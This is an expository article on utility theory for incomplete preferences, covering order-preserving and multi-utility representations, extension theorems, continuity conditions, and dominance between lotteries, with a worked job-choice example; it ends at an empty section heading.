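# Representing incomplete preferences by utility functions, and reasoning with expected utility without completeness

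## Incomplete preferences and what it means to represent them

Decision theory describes what an agent wants by a preference relation, a record of which options the agent considers at least as good as which others. A utility function represents this relation by assigning higher numbers to better options. When options carry risk, the standard theory ranks them by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. Schmeidler and Wakker note in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation* that most accounts credit the idea to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738.

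Standard utility theory makes the strong assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Someone choosing between two careers, for example, may find neither better without finding them equally good. Since the 1960s, economists and philosophers have asked how much of the theory still holds without this assumption. Much of it does, but a single number for each option can no longer fully represent the agent's preferences.

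### The relation and its parts

Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y". A quasipreference is a relation ≿ with two properties. It is reflexive, so that every x is at least as good as itself, and it is transitive, so that x ≿ y and y ≿ z together give x ≿ z. Most of the literature uses other names for the same thing: preorder, quasi-order, or incomplete preference relation. Everything else comes from ≿ by definition, here as in Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*:

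- x ≻ y (strict preference) means that x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not.
- x ∼ y (indifference) means that x ≿ y and y ≿ x both hold.
- x and y are incomparable when neither x ≿ y nor y ≿ x holds.

Completeness is the requirement that no two options be incomparable. A quasipreference may happen to be complete; the definition permits gaps without demanding them.

Suppose a person has two ways of scoring five possible job outcomes. The first, u1, gives most weight to pay, and the second, u2, gives most weight to the work itself.

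| Outcome | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 50 |
| A+ | 90 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 80 |
| C | 62 | 62 |

She considers one job at least as good as another exactly when both of its scores are at least as high. This ranks five of the ten pairs: A+ ≻ A, A+ ≻ W, A ≻ W, B ≻ W and C ≻ W. The other five pairs are incomparable: A and B, A+ and B, A and C, A+ and C, and B and C. She is not indifferent between any two different jobs, since that would require a tie on both scores.

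### Telling a gap from a tie

Neither A nor B is better than the other, but the small-improvement test shows that they are not equally good either. A+ is A with something added, and A+ ≻ A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But it is not, because its second score is 60 and B's is 80.

In general, suppose x ∼ y and x+ ≻ x. Transitivity gives x+ ≿ y. If y ≿ x+ also held, then x ≿ y would imply x ≿ x+, contradicting x+ ≻ x. Hence x+ ≻ y. Therefore, if x+ is better than x but not better than y, x ∼ y is false. x ≻ y is also false, since it would imply x+ ≻ y. But y could still be better than x, so concluding that the two are incomparable requires ruling that out separately.

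All of this assumes transitivity, and real indifference may not be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long row of coffee cups, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, yet for this drinker the unsweetened first cup is clearly better than the syrupy last one. Suppose there are only three cups, and the drinker notices only a difference of two steps. Cup 0 is better than cup 2, but he cannot tell cup 1 from either. Improving cup 2 into cup 0 does not make it better than cup 1, so by the test, cups 1 and 2 would not count as equally good, only because his palate is coarse. In practice, trying a larger improvement helps to distinguish coarse discrimination from incomplete preference. A fairly small increase is enough for the drinker to taste a difference, whereas job A needs its second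 score raised by 30 points before it becomes better than B. There is no sharp line between the two cases, though, and the theory of quasipreferences assumes transitivity.

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book founded the theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities, saw how hard it is to distinguish a gap from a tie. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), he settled on the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is complete because two options cannot each be strictly better than the other, so at least one of them is not preferred to the other. In the jobs example, A+ is not preferred to B, and B is not preferred to A, but A+ is preferred to A. The relation is therefore not transitive for anyone with real gaps in their preferences.

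### Why anyone doubts completeness

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility its modern axioms in the 1940s, openly assumed that preferences are complete. They imagined a person who "possesses a clear intuition of preference" between any two events (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*).

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He granted that other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found completeness, unlike the others, hard to accept even as a norm. Some comparisons involve far-fetched situations that a person will never face, some are too complex for intuition to settle, and some can only be made roughly. In Aumann's example, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and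 a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery when the chances are reversed, but will not say at exactly what odds the preference flips. Aumann asked whether it is "rational" to force a decision in such cases, and he plainly thought it was not.

The argument makes it plausible that a reasonable person can lack a preference, but it doesn't settle whether lacking one will harm her. The usual argument that it will is the money pump, in which a series of trades leaves her worse off by her own standards.

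Defenders of completeness also reply that people do, in the end, make choices, as *Constructive Decision Theory* reports. Someone forced to choose between A and B will take one, but she may take A without judging it to be at least as good as B. Completeness is close to trivial if "prefers" just means "would pick", but gaps in preference look ordinary if it means judging one option to be at least as good as the other. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, uses the example of a consumer who wants both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Offered four apples for two oranges, she prefers neither the trade nor the fruit she already has, and she is not indifferent between them.

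Cailloux and Destercke try to make completeness testable. On their definition, a person prefers a to b when she feels at least as drawn to a as to b, and this feeling persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. Completeness is then the claim that she has a stable answer for every pair, and experiments count against it. They describe one by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which two methods of eliciting preferences that ought to agree gave different results. One programme would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up.

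This is good evidence that people's answers don't directly reveal a complete ranking. It is weaker evidence of gaps in any one person's preferences, since different people answered the two questions, and a defender of completeness can say that everyone had a complete ranking but one of the methods distorted it. Asking about hesitation comes closer to testing for gaps in one person's preferences. Cailloux and Destercke mention Danan and Ziegelmeyer's proposal to count two options as incomparable when a person will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them.

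Gaps in a preference ranking also differ in whether reflection could close them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases where reflection would uncover a definite ranking, cases where it could lead to any of several rankings, and cases it would not settle at all, such as whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. The formal theory does not distinguish these cases, since in each of them ≿ does not rank the pair. Groups can have gaps in their preferences too. A committee that ranks x above y only when all its members do will leave pairs unranked when they disagree, even if each member has a complete ranking.

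### Lotteries and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. A sure outcome counts as the lottery that gives it probability 1. If p(z) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome z, the expected utility of p under a function u is

E_p[u] = Σ p(z) u(z),

with the sum running over the outcomes. Let L be the lottery with a three-in-four chance of A+ and a one-in-four chance of W. Its expected score under u1 is ¾ × 90 + ¼ × 0 = 67.5, and under u2 it is 45.

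Lotteries can serve as prizes in other lotteries. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives a chance α of playing p and otherwise plays r. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns a preference relation over lotteries that meets four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
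- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of them is worse. No prize is so good, or so bad, that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem states that a relation meets all four conditions exactly when some function u on outcomes satisfies p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

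The method for finding u shows what completeness contributes. We set the utility of W to 0 and that of A+ to 1. We then offer the person a choice between A for sure and a lottery that gives A+ with probability p and W otherwise, and vary p. She prefers A when p is near 0 and the lottery when p is near 1. Completeness and continuity together guarantee a break-even probability at which she is indifferent, and that probability is the utility of A. Someone who cared only about u1 would name 80/90, or 8/9, as the break-even probability. Aumann's cocoa drinker has a preference when p is near 0 or near 1 but declines to name a break-even probability.

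### Why one exact function is too much to ask

Suppose a single function u represents a preference relation exactly, meaning that x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). For any x and y, either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), because both values are real numbers. Therefore either x ≿ y or y ≿ x, so the relation is complete.

No real-valued function can exactly represent an incomplete preference relation, because any two real numbers can be compared, while the relation leaves some pairs of options unranked. The same result holds for lotteries when expected utilities replace utilities. Exact representation also requires the relation to be transitive, as Leonetti (2022) points out in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*. Representing an incomplete relation with numbers therefore means giving up some part of exact representation by a single function, and there are two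 standard ways to do this.

### One order-preserving function

We can keep a single function u but require only that if x ≻ y then u(x) > u(y), and if x ∼ y then u(x) = u(y). Economists call such an order-preserving utility a Richter–Peleg representation, after two of the people who first studied it. For the five jobs, a weighted sum of the two scores can serve as u.

| Outcome | u1 + u2 | 2u1 + u2 | u1 + 2u2 |
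|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 130 | 210 | 180 |
| A+ | 150 | 240 | 210 |
| B | 130 | 180 | 210 |
| C | 124 | 186 | 186 |

In every column, A+ is above A and W is below everything else, so each column is order-preserving. The columns differ in their other rankings. C is below A in the first two columns and above it in the third. A and B tie in the first column, though the person is not indifferent between them.

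Such a function preserves every ranking in the relation and provides a single quantity to maximise. If x has the highest number on a menu, nothing on the menu is strictly better than x, because a strictly better option would have a higher number.

The utility function does not show which alternatives are incomparable. Gorno and Monteiro stress that equal values may mean either indifference or incomparability, and the function cannot be used to tell which. If u(x) > u(y), we can conclude only that y is not at least as good as x; x may be better, or the two may be incomparable. The person in the example does not prefer A to C, but someone who saw only the first column would naturally suppose that she does.

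### A set of functions

The alternative is a multi-utility representation, which keeps the "if and only if" but replaces the single function with a set U of functions. Then x ≿ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. The set {u1, u2} represents the preferences over jobs in this way, by construction. If u(x) > u(y) for some u in U and u(x) < u(y) for another, x and y are incomparable. If u(x) = u(y) for every u in U, then x ∼ y.

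The set of functions determines the whole relation, including which options are incomparable. Conversely, as Leonetti observes, any set of functions read in this way yields a reflexive and transitive relation, because each function's ranking has both properties and unanimity preserves them. But there is no longer a single quantity to maximise, and the set {u1, u2} does not identify a best option among A, B and C.

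Different sets of utility functions can represent the same relation. For example, adding u1 + u2 to {u1, u2} leaves the relation unchanged, because if both functions score one job at least as high as another, so does their sum. Also, a single function in the set need not be order-preserving. If a sixth job scored (80, 60), the person would strictly prefer it to A, but u1 would give both jobs 80.

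A set of utility functions can reproduce a person's preferences without her mind containing a separate valuer for each function. The set can be interpreted as a committee, or as the several tastes that one person suspects she may turn out to have. Leonetti mentions an interpretation of the second kind, but the definition requires neither.

### The same two substitutes for lotteries

Both ideas carry over when expected utilities replace utilities. An Aumann utility is a function u whose expectation is order-preserving, meaning that p ≻ q implies E_p[u] > E_q[u], and p ∼ q implies E_p[u] = E_q[u]. The name comes from Aumann (1962), which developed a counterpart of von Neumann–Morgenstern theory without completeness. Aumann (1964), a short correction with the same main title, *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, repaired a false theorem in that paper and made a matching repair to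 another. An expected multi-utility representation is a set U of functions such that p ≿ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned this idea in passing.

Suppose the person with the five jobs also ranks lotteries by her two expected scores, which her ranking of the jobs alone does not require. Then L, with expected scores of 67.5 and 45, is better than W and worse than A, which has 80 and 50. L is incomparable with C, because 67.5 is above 62 and 45 is below it.

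Suppose she again faces the calibrating choice between A for sure and a lottery that gives A+ with probability p and W otherwise. The lottery's expected scores are 90p and 60p. A is better when p is at most 5/6 (about 83%), the lottery is better when p is at least 8/9 (about 89%), and the two are incomparable when p is strictly between these values. She is not indifferent at any probability, so she has no break-even point, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern procedure needs.

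## Putting numbers on the outcomes themselves

A quasipreference is transitive by definition, but a person's stated comparisons may not be. An analyst usually starts from a list of answers, such as "job A is at least as good as job B" and "job B is strictly better than job C". If the answers contradict one another, no assignment of numbers can represent them all, so the analyst checks for contradictions first.

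### Checking a list of comparisons

Suppose we draw an arrow from x to y for each answer "x is at least as good as y", and mark the arrow if the answer was "strictly better". "Equally good" gives two unmarked arrows, one in each direction. A cycle is a path along the arrows that ends where it began. There is a complete and transitive ranking that respects every answer if and only if no cycle contains a marked arrow.

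One direction is easy to prove. In a transitive ranking, following an arrow never leads to anything better, and following a marked arrow leads to something strictly worse, so a path that crosses a marked arrow cannot return to its start.

For the other direction, suppose no cycle contains a marked arrow. Let x ≿ y hold whenever some path leads from x to y, and let every outcome be at least as good as itself. This relation, the transitive closure of the answers, is a quasipreference. It also respects the marked arrows. If she called x strictly better than y, no path leads from y back to x, so x ≻ y. The remaining step is to rank the pairs of outcomes that this relation leaves unranked.

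Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that a transitive but incomplete preference can always be extended to a complete one that keeps every strict preference. Given an incomparable pair x and y, we declare x better and add whatever transitivity then implies, so that a becomes at least as good as b whenever a ≿ x and y ≿ b. This could undo an existing strict preference a ≻ b only by making b at least as good as a, which requires b ≿ x and y ≿ a. But then y ≿ a ≻ b ≿ x, so y ≿ x, which contradicts the assumption that x and y were incomparable. With finitely many outcomes, repeating the step eventually makes every pair comparable. *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) treats the finite case separately. For infinite sets, the proof uses the axiom of choice, so it shows that a complete ranking exists without constructing one. The step works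 equally well with y declared better, so some completions rank x above y and others rank y above x.

Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition for a complete extension to exist in 1976. As Nishimura and Ok (2018) state it in *Preference Structures*, a relation R has a complete extension exactly when no chain of R-comparisons runs from x down to y while y is strictly better than x. Their definition of an extension requires strict preferences to stay strict. Without that requirement, every relation would have a complete extension, because a ranking on which everything ties would count as one. *Theory Szpilrajn*, a machine-checked formalisation of order extension, has the same requirement.

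Suzumura's version doesn't mark which preferences are strict. It treats x as strictly better than y whenever the relation contains x ≿ y but not y ≿ x. This is right for a finished relation, but a list of answers may omit y ≿ x even when the person is indifferent. For example, someone who says that A is at least as good as C, C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A may be indifferent among the three, but Suzumura's version counts her answers as a cycle of three strict preferences.

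To find a contradictory cycle, take each marked arrow, say from x to y, and follow every path that leaves y. If a path reaches x, it forms a contradiction with the marked arrow. Suppose the person with the five jobs calls A+ strictly better than A, and on other occasions says that A is at least as good as C, C at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+. From A the arrows lead to C, then B, then A+, where the marked arrow began. A ranking can fit any three of these answers, but not all four.

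The test has to look for circles that mix strict preference with indifference, as well as circles made up entirely of strict preferences. The coffee drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 2 and cannot tell cup 1 from either. If he reports "cannot tell" as "equally good", his answers contain only one strict preference, which cannot form a circle by itself. They still fail the test, because the arrows run from cup 0 to cup 2 to cup 1 and back to cup 0. Numbers that matched his answers would have to make cup 0 both higher than cup 2 and equal to it.

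A failed check shows that at least one answer must be dropped, but not which one. The person can reconsider, or the analyst can discard answers by a rule, such as the transitive core described by Nishimura and Ok. The core ranks x at least as high as y only if x does at least as well as y against every outcome. That is, anything at least as good as x is also at least as good as y, and x is at least as good as anything that y is at least as good as. The result is always a quasipreference. For the three cups, it is the full order 0 ≻ 1 ≻ 2. The drinker cannot taste the difference between cups 0 and 1, but the core ranks cup 0 higher because he prefers it to cup 2 and does not prefer cup 1 to cup 2. If three outcomes form a cycle of strict preferences, the core does not rank any of them against another.

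### One function, by counting

If the comparisons form a quasipreference on finitely many outcomes, we can construct an order-preserving utility n by counting. Let n(x) be the number of outcomes that x is at least as good as, including x itself. For the five jobs, n(W) = 1, n(A) = n(B) = n(C) = 2 and n(A+) = 3.

To see that it works in general, suppose x ≿ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so n(x) ≥ n(y). If x ∼ y, the same argument in reverse gives n(x) = n(y). If x ≻ y, then x is included in the count for n(x) but not in the count for n(y), so n(x) > n(y).

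The counts for incomparable outcomes depend on which other outcomes are on the list. In the example, B has a lower count than A+. If we add two more jobs that she ranks between W and B but cannot compare with A, A+ or C, B's count rises to 4 while A+'s stays at 3, even though neither B nor A+ has changed.

Counting breaks down for infinite sets. If the outcomes are whole-dollar gains and losses, each of them is at least as good as infinitely many others. For a countable set, one whose members we can list as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, weights solve the problem. Give the first outcome on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and let

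u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n with x ≿ zₙ.

The weights add up to at most 1, so the sum is always finite. The proof is the same as before. If x ≿ y, the sum for x includes every weight in the sum for y, and if x ≻ y it also includes the weight of x, which is positive.

If the jobs are listed in the order W, A, A+, B, C, their values in units of 1/32 are W 16, A 24, A+ 28, B 18 and C 17. Moving B to the front of the list changes the values to W 8, A 12, A+ 14, B 24 and C 9. Both functions are order-preserving, but B is well below A+ in the first and well above it in the second.

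Equal numbers may mean either indifference or incomparability. Changing the weights to 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on removes this ambiguity, though unequal numbers remain ambiguous. Each of these weights is larger than all the later ones combined, so different collections of outcomes always have different totals. Two outcomes then get the same number only if they are at least as good as exactly the same things, which means that the agent is indifferent between them. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) studies functions with this property and shows that one exists whenever a countable set of functions reproduces the relation.

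### Where the real numbers run out

Even complete preferences may have no utility function when the set of outcomes is uncountable. For example, suppose an outcome is a pair of real numbers, such as a level of safety and a level of pay, and an agent cares about pay only to break ties in safety. Then (x₁, x₂) ≿ (y₁, y₂) if x₁ > y₁, or if x₁ = y₁ and x₂ ≥ y₂. This is called the lexicographic order on the plane because dictionaries order words the same way.

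No function u preserves this order. If one did, then u(r, 1) > u(r, 0) for each safety level r, because the outcome (r, 1) is better than (r, 0). If s is a higher safety level than r, then (s, 0) is better than (r, 1), so the interval between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1) lies entirely above the interval between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1). Each interval contains a rational number, so there would be a different rational for each safety level. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many safety levels and only countably many rationals.

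John Chipman concluded that utility is by nature a lexicographically ordered list of numbers rather than a single number. *Continuous Multi-Utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (Bosi, Daris and Zuanon, 2024) compares his approach with representation by sets of real-valued functions.

The same failure occurs with incomplete preferences that people have serious reasons to hold. *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) reports a result by Banerjee and Dubey about infinite sequences of generations, each with a level of welfare between 0 and 1. No order-preserving utility exists for any quasipreference over such sequences that is impartial about which generation gets which level and ranks one sequence above another when some generation is better off in it and none is worse off.

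To avoid the failure, it is enough to have a countable collection D of outcomes such that whenever x ≻ y, some d in D has x ≿ d but not y ≿ d. The utility of x is then the sum of the weights of the members of D that x is at least as good as, and the same proof shows that this utility preserves the order. This is a separability condition, where d separates x from y. It fails in the lexicographic plane because only points with safety level r can separate (r, 1) from (r, 0), so D would need a different member for each of the uncountably many values of r. The condition holds if the outcomes are all possible pairs of scores, and one pair is at least as good as another when both of its scores are at least as high. The pairs of rational numbers can then serve as D, even though the set of outcomes is uncountable.

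Richter, Peleg and Jaffray proved theorems that replace countability with conditions of separability or continuity. One version, which Alcantud and colleagues use, has two conditions. First, for every strict preference x ≻ y, there is a continuous function that never falls as outcomes improve and is higher at x than at y. Second, the space of outcomes is second countable, meaning that countably many basic regions generate all its open sets, as in ordinary Euclidean space. A continuous order-preserving utility then exists. By continuity, a function that separates x from y also separates all pairs close enough to them, so in a second countable space countably many functions cover every strictly ranked pair. A weighted sum of those functions, rescaled to keep them bounded, preserves the whole order.

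### A set of functions that always works

A set of functions that reproduces the order exactly always exists, whereas a single function that preserves it may not. For each outcome z, let the indicator function 1_z(x) be 1 if x is at least as good as z (x ≿ z) and 0 otherwise. The indicators for the five jobs are as follows.

| Outcome | 1_W | 1_A | 1_A+ | 1_B | 1_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
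| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can show that x ≿ y if and only if 1_z(x) ≥ 1_z(y) for every z. If x ≿ y, then y ≿ z implies x ≿ z, so every indicator that is 1 at y is also 1 at x. Conversely, suppose every indicator is at least as high at x as at y. The indicator 1_y is 1 at y, because y is at least as good as itself. So it is also 1 at x, which means x ≿ y.

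The proof uses only reflexivity and transitivity, so every quasipreference has a multi-utility representation. Alcantud and colleagues credit this result to Evren and Ok's *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* (2011). Adding up each row of the table gives the earlier counts, and the weighted sums for countable sets use the same indicators. In the lexicographic plane, the indicators reproduce the order, but there are uncountably many of them, so no weighted sum can include them all.

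Individually, the indicators are poor guides to choice. Someone who maximised 1_W would be satisfied with any of the five jobs, including W, the worst. A set in which every function is order-preserving would be better, because an option that maximises any one of the functions has nothing strictly better on the menu. Alcantud and colleagues show that such a set exists exactly when there is at least one order-preserving utility f. Given f and any set V that reproduces the order, we can form all the functions v + αf, with v in V and α a positive rational number. Each is order-preserving, because v never falls as outcomes improve and αf strictly rises. The new set also reproduces the order, because if x is not at least as good as y, some v in V has v(x) < v(y), and for a small enough α the added term cannot reverse that inequality. Following Özgür Evren, Alcantud and colleagues interpret each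 function in such a set as describing a possible self of the agent.

### Asking for continuous functions

Indicators jump from 0 to 1, but for outcomes such as quantities of goods, economists usually want a tiny change in an outcome to cause only a small change in its utility.

Upper semicontinuity is weaker than continuity and easy to obtain. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a point is never lower than the values it approaches near that point, which is enough to guarantee a maximum on any compact menu. The indicator of a closed set is upper semicontinuous. So if every set "at least as good as z" is closed, meaning that it contains its own limits, the indicators of these sets form an upper semicontinuous representation.

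Full continuity requires more of the preferences. Suppose a set of continuous functions reproduces the order, and two sequences of outcomes converge to x and y, with each member of the first at least as good as the corresponding member of the second. Every function in the set then gives each member of the first sequence at least as high a value as its counterpart, and by continuity gives x at least as high a value as y, so x ≿ y. A relation that is preserved in the limit in this way is called closed. The lexicographic order is not closed, so no set of continuous functions can reproduce it. A safety level of 1/n with no pay is better than a safety level of 0 with a pay of 1, however large n is, but in the limit the safety advantage disappears and the ranking reverses.

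In familiar spaces, closedness is also sufficient for a continuous multi-utility representation. *On continuous multi-utility representations of semi-closed and closed preorders* (Bosi and Herden, 2015) cites a theorem by Vladimir Levin that covers every closed quasipreference on a locally compact and σ-compact Hausdorff space. These spaces include every finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Evren and Ok, who proved related results, call the requirements for such representations "surprisingly weak", except when the set of functions must be finite.

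Levin's theorem does not extend much further. Bosi and Herden prove that, on a connected metrizable space, every closed quasipreference has a continuous representation if and only if the space is locally compact and second countable. Infinite-dimensional normed spaces, which economists use to model endless streams of consumption, are connected and metrizable but not locally compact, so each has a closed quasipreference with no continuous representation.

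### How many functions it takes

With finitely many outcomes, there are finitely many indicators, but often more than necessary. The five jobs have five indicators, although two functions are enough. Only the order of the scores matters here, so ranks from 0 to 4 can replace the scores.

| Outcome | u1 | Rank r1 | u2 | Rank r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 80 | 3 | 50 | 1 |
| A+ | 90 | 4 | 60 | 2 |
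| B | 50 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| C | 62 | 2 | 62 | 3 |

Both rankings put A+ above A and every other job above W. They disagree about the other five pairs, which are exactly the incomparable ones. A single function could not represent these preferences because they are incomplete, so at least two are needed.

*The classification of preordered spaces in terms of monotones* (2022) calls this minimum the dimension of the relation. The idea goes back to Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller, who in 1941 defined the dimension of an order as the smallest number of complete orders needed so that one item ranks above another in the original order exactly when it does in all of them. The two notions can differ on infinite sets, because a complete order may have no utility function.

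Some small relations need more than two functions. *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives an example with six outcomes, which we can read as a choice of perks. Three of the outcomes are single perks (a bonus, extra leave and training), and the other three are the possible pairs. The agent ranks each pair above the two perks it contains and makes no other comparisons. Three functions reproduce this order, one for each perk. Each function assigns 1 to the outcomes that include its perk and 0 to the others.

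Two functions cannot do it. The bonus is incomparable with the pair that leaves it out, so some function v must put the bonus strictly above that pair. The same is true of leave and of training. But no single v can do this for two perks at once. If it did so for both the bonus and leave, then

v(bonus) > v(leave and training) ≥ v(leave) > v(bonus and training) ≥ v(bonus),

which is impossible. Each perk therefore needs a function of its own.

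The same argument works for any number of perks if each larger package contains all but one of them. With infinitely many perks, no finite set of functions can reproduce the order, even though the outcomes are countable. Candeal's second example has this structure.

Candeal's general theorem applies to quasipreferences without ties between different outcomes. Finitely many functions reproduce such a relation if and only if it meets two conditions. It must rank one outcome above another exactly when all of some finite set of complete orders do, and it must satisfy a separability condition, which always holds on countable sets. The lexicographic plane shows why uncountable sets need the second condition. It is already one complete order, but if finitely many functions reproduced it, their sum would be an order-preserving utility, and none exists. An earlier paper, *A characterization of two-agent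 Pareto representable orderings* (Candeal, 2023), determines when two functions are enough. *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation* (Ok, 2002) had already obtained continuous and semicontinuous representations by a list of utilities for preferences that are "not too incomplete".

If every function must be order-preserving, a finite set may be unable to reproduce the order. This happens in the earlier example, where the outcomes are all possible pairs of scores. The two scores reproduce the order, but neither is order-preserving, since each ignores improvements in the other. The sums u1 + αu2, for every positive α, are all order-preserving and together reproduce the order, but there are infinitely many of them. Alcantud and colleagues prove that, on a connected space, no finite set of continuous order-preserving functions can reproduce an incomplete relation that contains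 at least one strict preference. With finitely many such functions, the outcomes strictly better than a given one would form an open set, as would the outcomes strictly worse. Schmeidler had shown in 1971 that, on a connected space, if these sets are open and the sets of outcomes weakly better and weakly worse than a given one are closed, the relation must be complete.

*The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) shows that some orders can be represented by finitely many functions but need infinitely many if each function must be order-preserving, even if the functions need not be continuous. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) proposes sets of partial functions, which need not assign a number to every outcome, as a more practical way to describe an order.

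### All the admissible functions at once

Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, looks for all the functions compatible with a relation instead of a small set that reproduces it. Aryal writes each comparison x ≿ y as a formal difference [x] − [y], the trade from y to x. Non-negative combinations of these trades form a cone of favourable trades. The compatible functions are those that give every favourable trade a non-negative value, and they also form a cone. When the set of outcomes is finite, finitely many linear inequalities define this second cone, and x ≿ y holds exactly when every function in it gives x at least as high a value as y.

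For the five jobs, the inequalities are u(A+) ≥ u(A) ≥ u(W), u(B) ≥ u(W) and u(C) ≥ u(W). Every solution is a constant plus a non-negative combination of the indicators 1_A, 1_A+, 1_B and 1_C. For instance, the first score is 80 × 1_A + 10 × 1_A+ + 50 × 1_B + 62 × 1_C, and the second has weights of 50, 10, 80 and 62. Here each further comparison would add an inequality and shrink the cone.

The cycle check is still needed because the inequalities are weak. If the stated comparisons contain a cycle, every function in the cone assigns the same number to all the outcomes in the cycle, and any strict preference among them is lost. By Aryal's result, x ≿ y follows from the data exactly when a chain of comparisons leads from x to y. Tracing paths along the arrows is a simpler way to test this than the integer programming Aryal suggests.

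The preprint is less reliable on infinite sets. It infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that any incomplete preference has at least one utility function. But the theorem only extends the preference to a complete order, which need not have a utility function. Banerjee and Dubey's welfare relations are counterexamples even if the function only has to be order-preserving. The preprint also describes the functions compatible with the lexicographic order as weighted sums αx₁ + βx₂. If β is positive, a large enough advantage in the second coordinate outweighs a small one in the first, so the sum ranks some outcomes in the wrong order.

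### Why averages of these numbers mean nothing yet

All of these numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. Squaring the scores in u1, or replacing them with ranks, leaves every comparison between jobs unchanged. The pairs {u1, u2} and {r1, r2} represent the same preferences over the five jobs, even though the step from W to B is five times the step from A to A+ in u1 and equal to it in r1.

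Averages do depend on the size of the steps. The lottery L gives a three-in-four chance of A+ and otherwise W. Its average is lower than A's value under both u1 and u2. Under r1 and r2, L averages 3 and 1.5, while A has 3 and 1, so L ties with A on r1 and beats it on r2. The first pair of functions therefore ranks A strictly above L and the second reverses this, though nothing in her ranking of the five jobs favours either pair.

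## What an order on outcomes alone settles about lotteries

The scores and the ranks order L and A differently because they space the jobs differently. For some other pairs of lotteries, the spacing makes no difference. For instance, half A+ and half B has a higher expected utility than half A and half B under every order-preserving utility function, because u(A+) > u(A). The order on outcomes is therefore enough to rank these two lotteries, and a simple test identifies all such pairs.

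### The upper-set test

An upper set is a set of outcomes that contains everything at least as good as any of its members. For the five jobs, {A+} and {A, A+} are upper sets, but {A} is not, because it leaves out A+. An upper set works like a minimum standard, because if an outcome meets the standard, so does anything at least as good.

Let p(U) be the total probability that lottery p gives to the outcomes in U. Then

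E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every order-preserving u, if and only if p(U) ≥ q(U) for every upper set U.

When this holds, p dominates q. For example, suppose p gives A+ with probability 50% and B with 50%, while q gives A with 50%, B with 30% and W with 20%. The five jobs have thirteen upper sets. Neither lottery can yield C, so adding C to a set does not change its probability, and only six non-empty sets need checking.

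| Upper set | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| {A+} | 50% | 0% |
| {A, A+} | 50% | 50% |
| {B} | 50% | 30% |
| {A+, B} | 100% | 30% |
| {A, A+, B} | 100% | 80% |
| all five jobs | 100% | 100% |

p is never behind, so it dominates q.

To see why the test works when there are finitely many outcomes, take any order-preserving u and list its values from lowest to highest as v₀, v₁, ..., v_k. Let U_i be the set of outcomes with utility at least v_i. Each U_i is an upper set, because anything at least as good as one of its members has at least as high a utility. An outcome's utility is v₀ plus one step for each U_i that contains it, so

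E_p[u] = v₀ + Σ (v_i − v_{i−1}) p(U_i).

Every step is positive, so if p gives every upper set at least as much probability as q does, then p has at least as high an expected utility as q.

Conversely, suppose p(U) < q(U) for some upper set U. The indicator of U (1 inside U, 0 outside) gives q the higher expectation. This function may not be order-preserving, but adding a small enough multiple of the counting function n makes it order-preserving and keeps q's expectation higher. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) extends the argument to infinite sets of outcomes by approximating each increasing function with finitely many steps.

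### First-order stochastic dominance without a complete order

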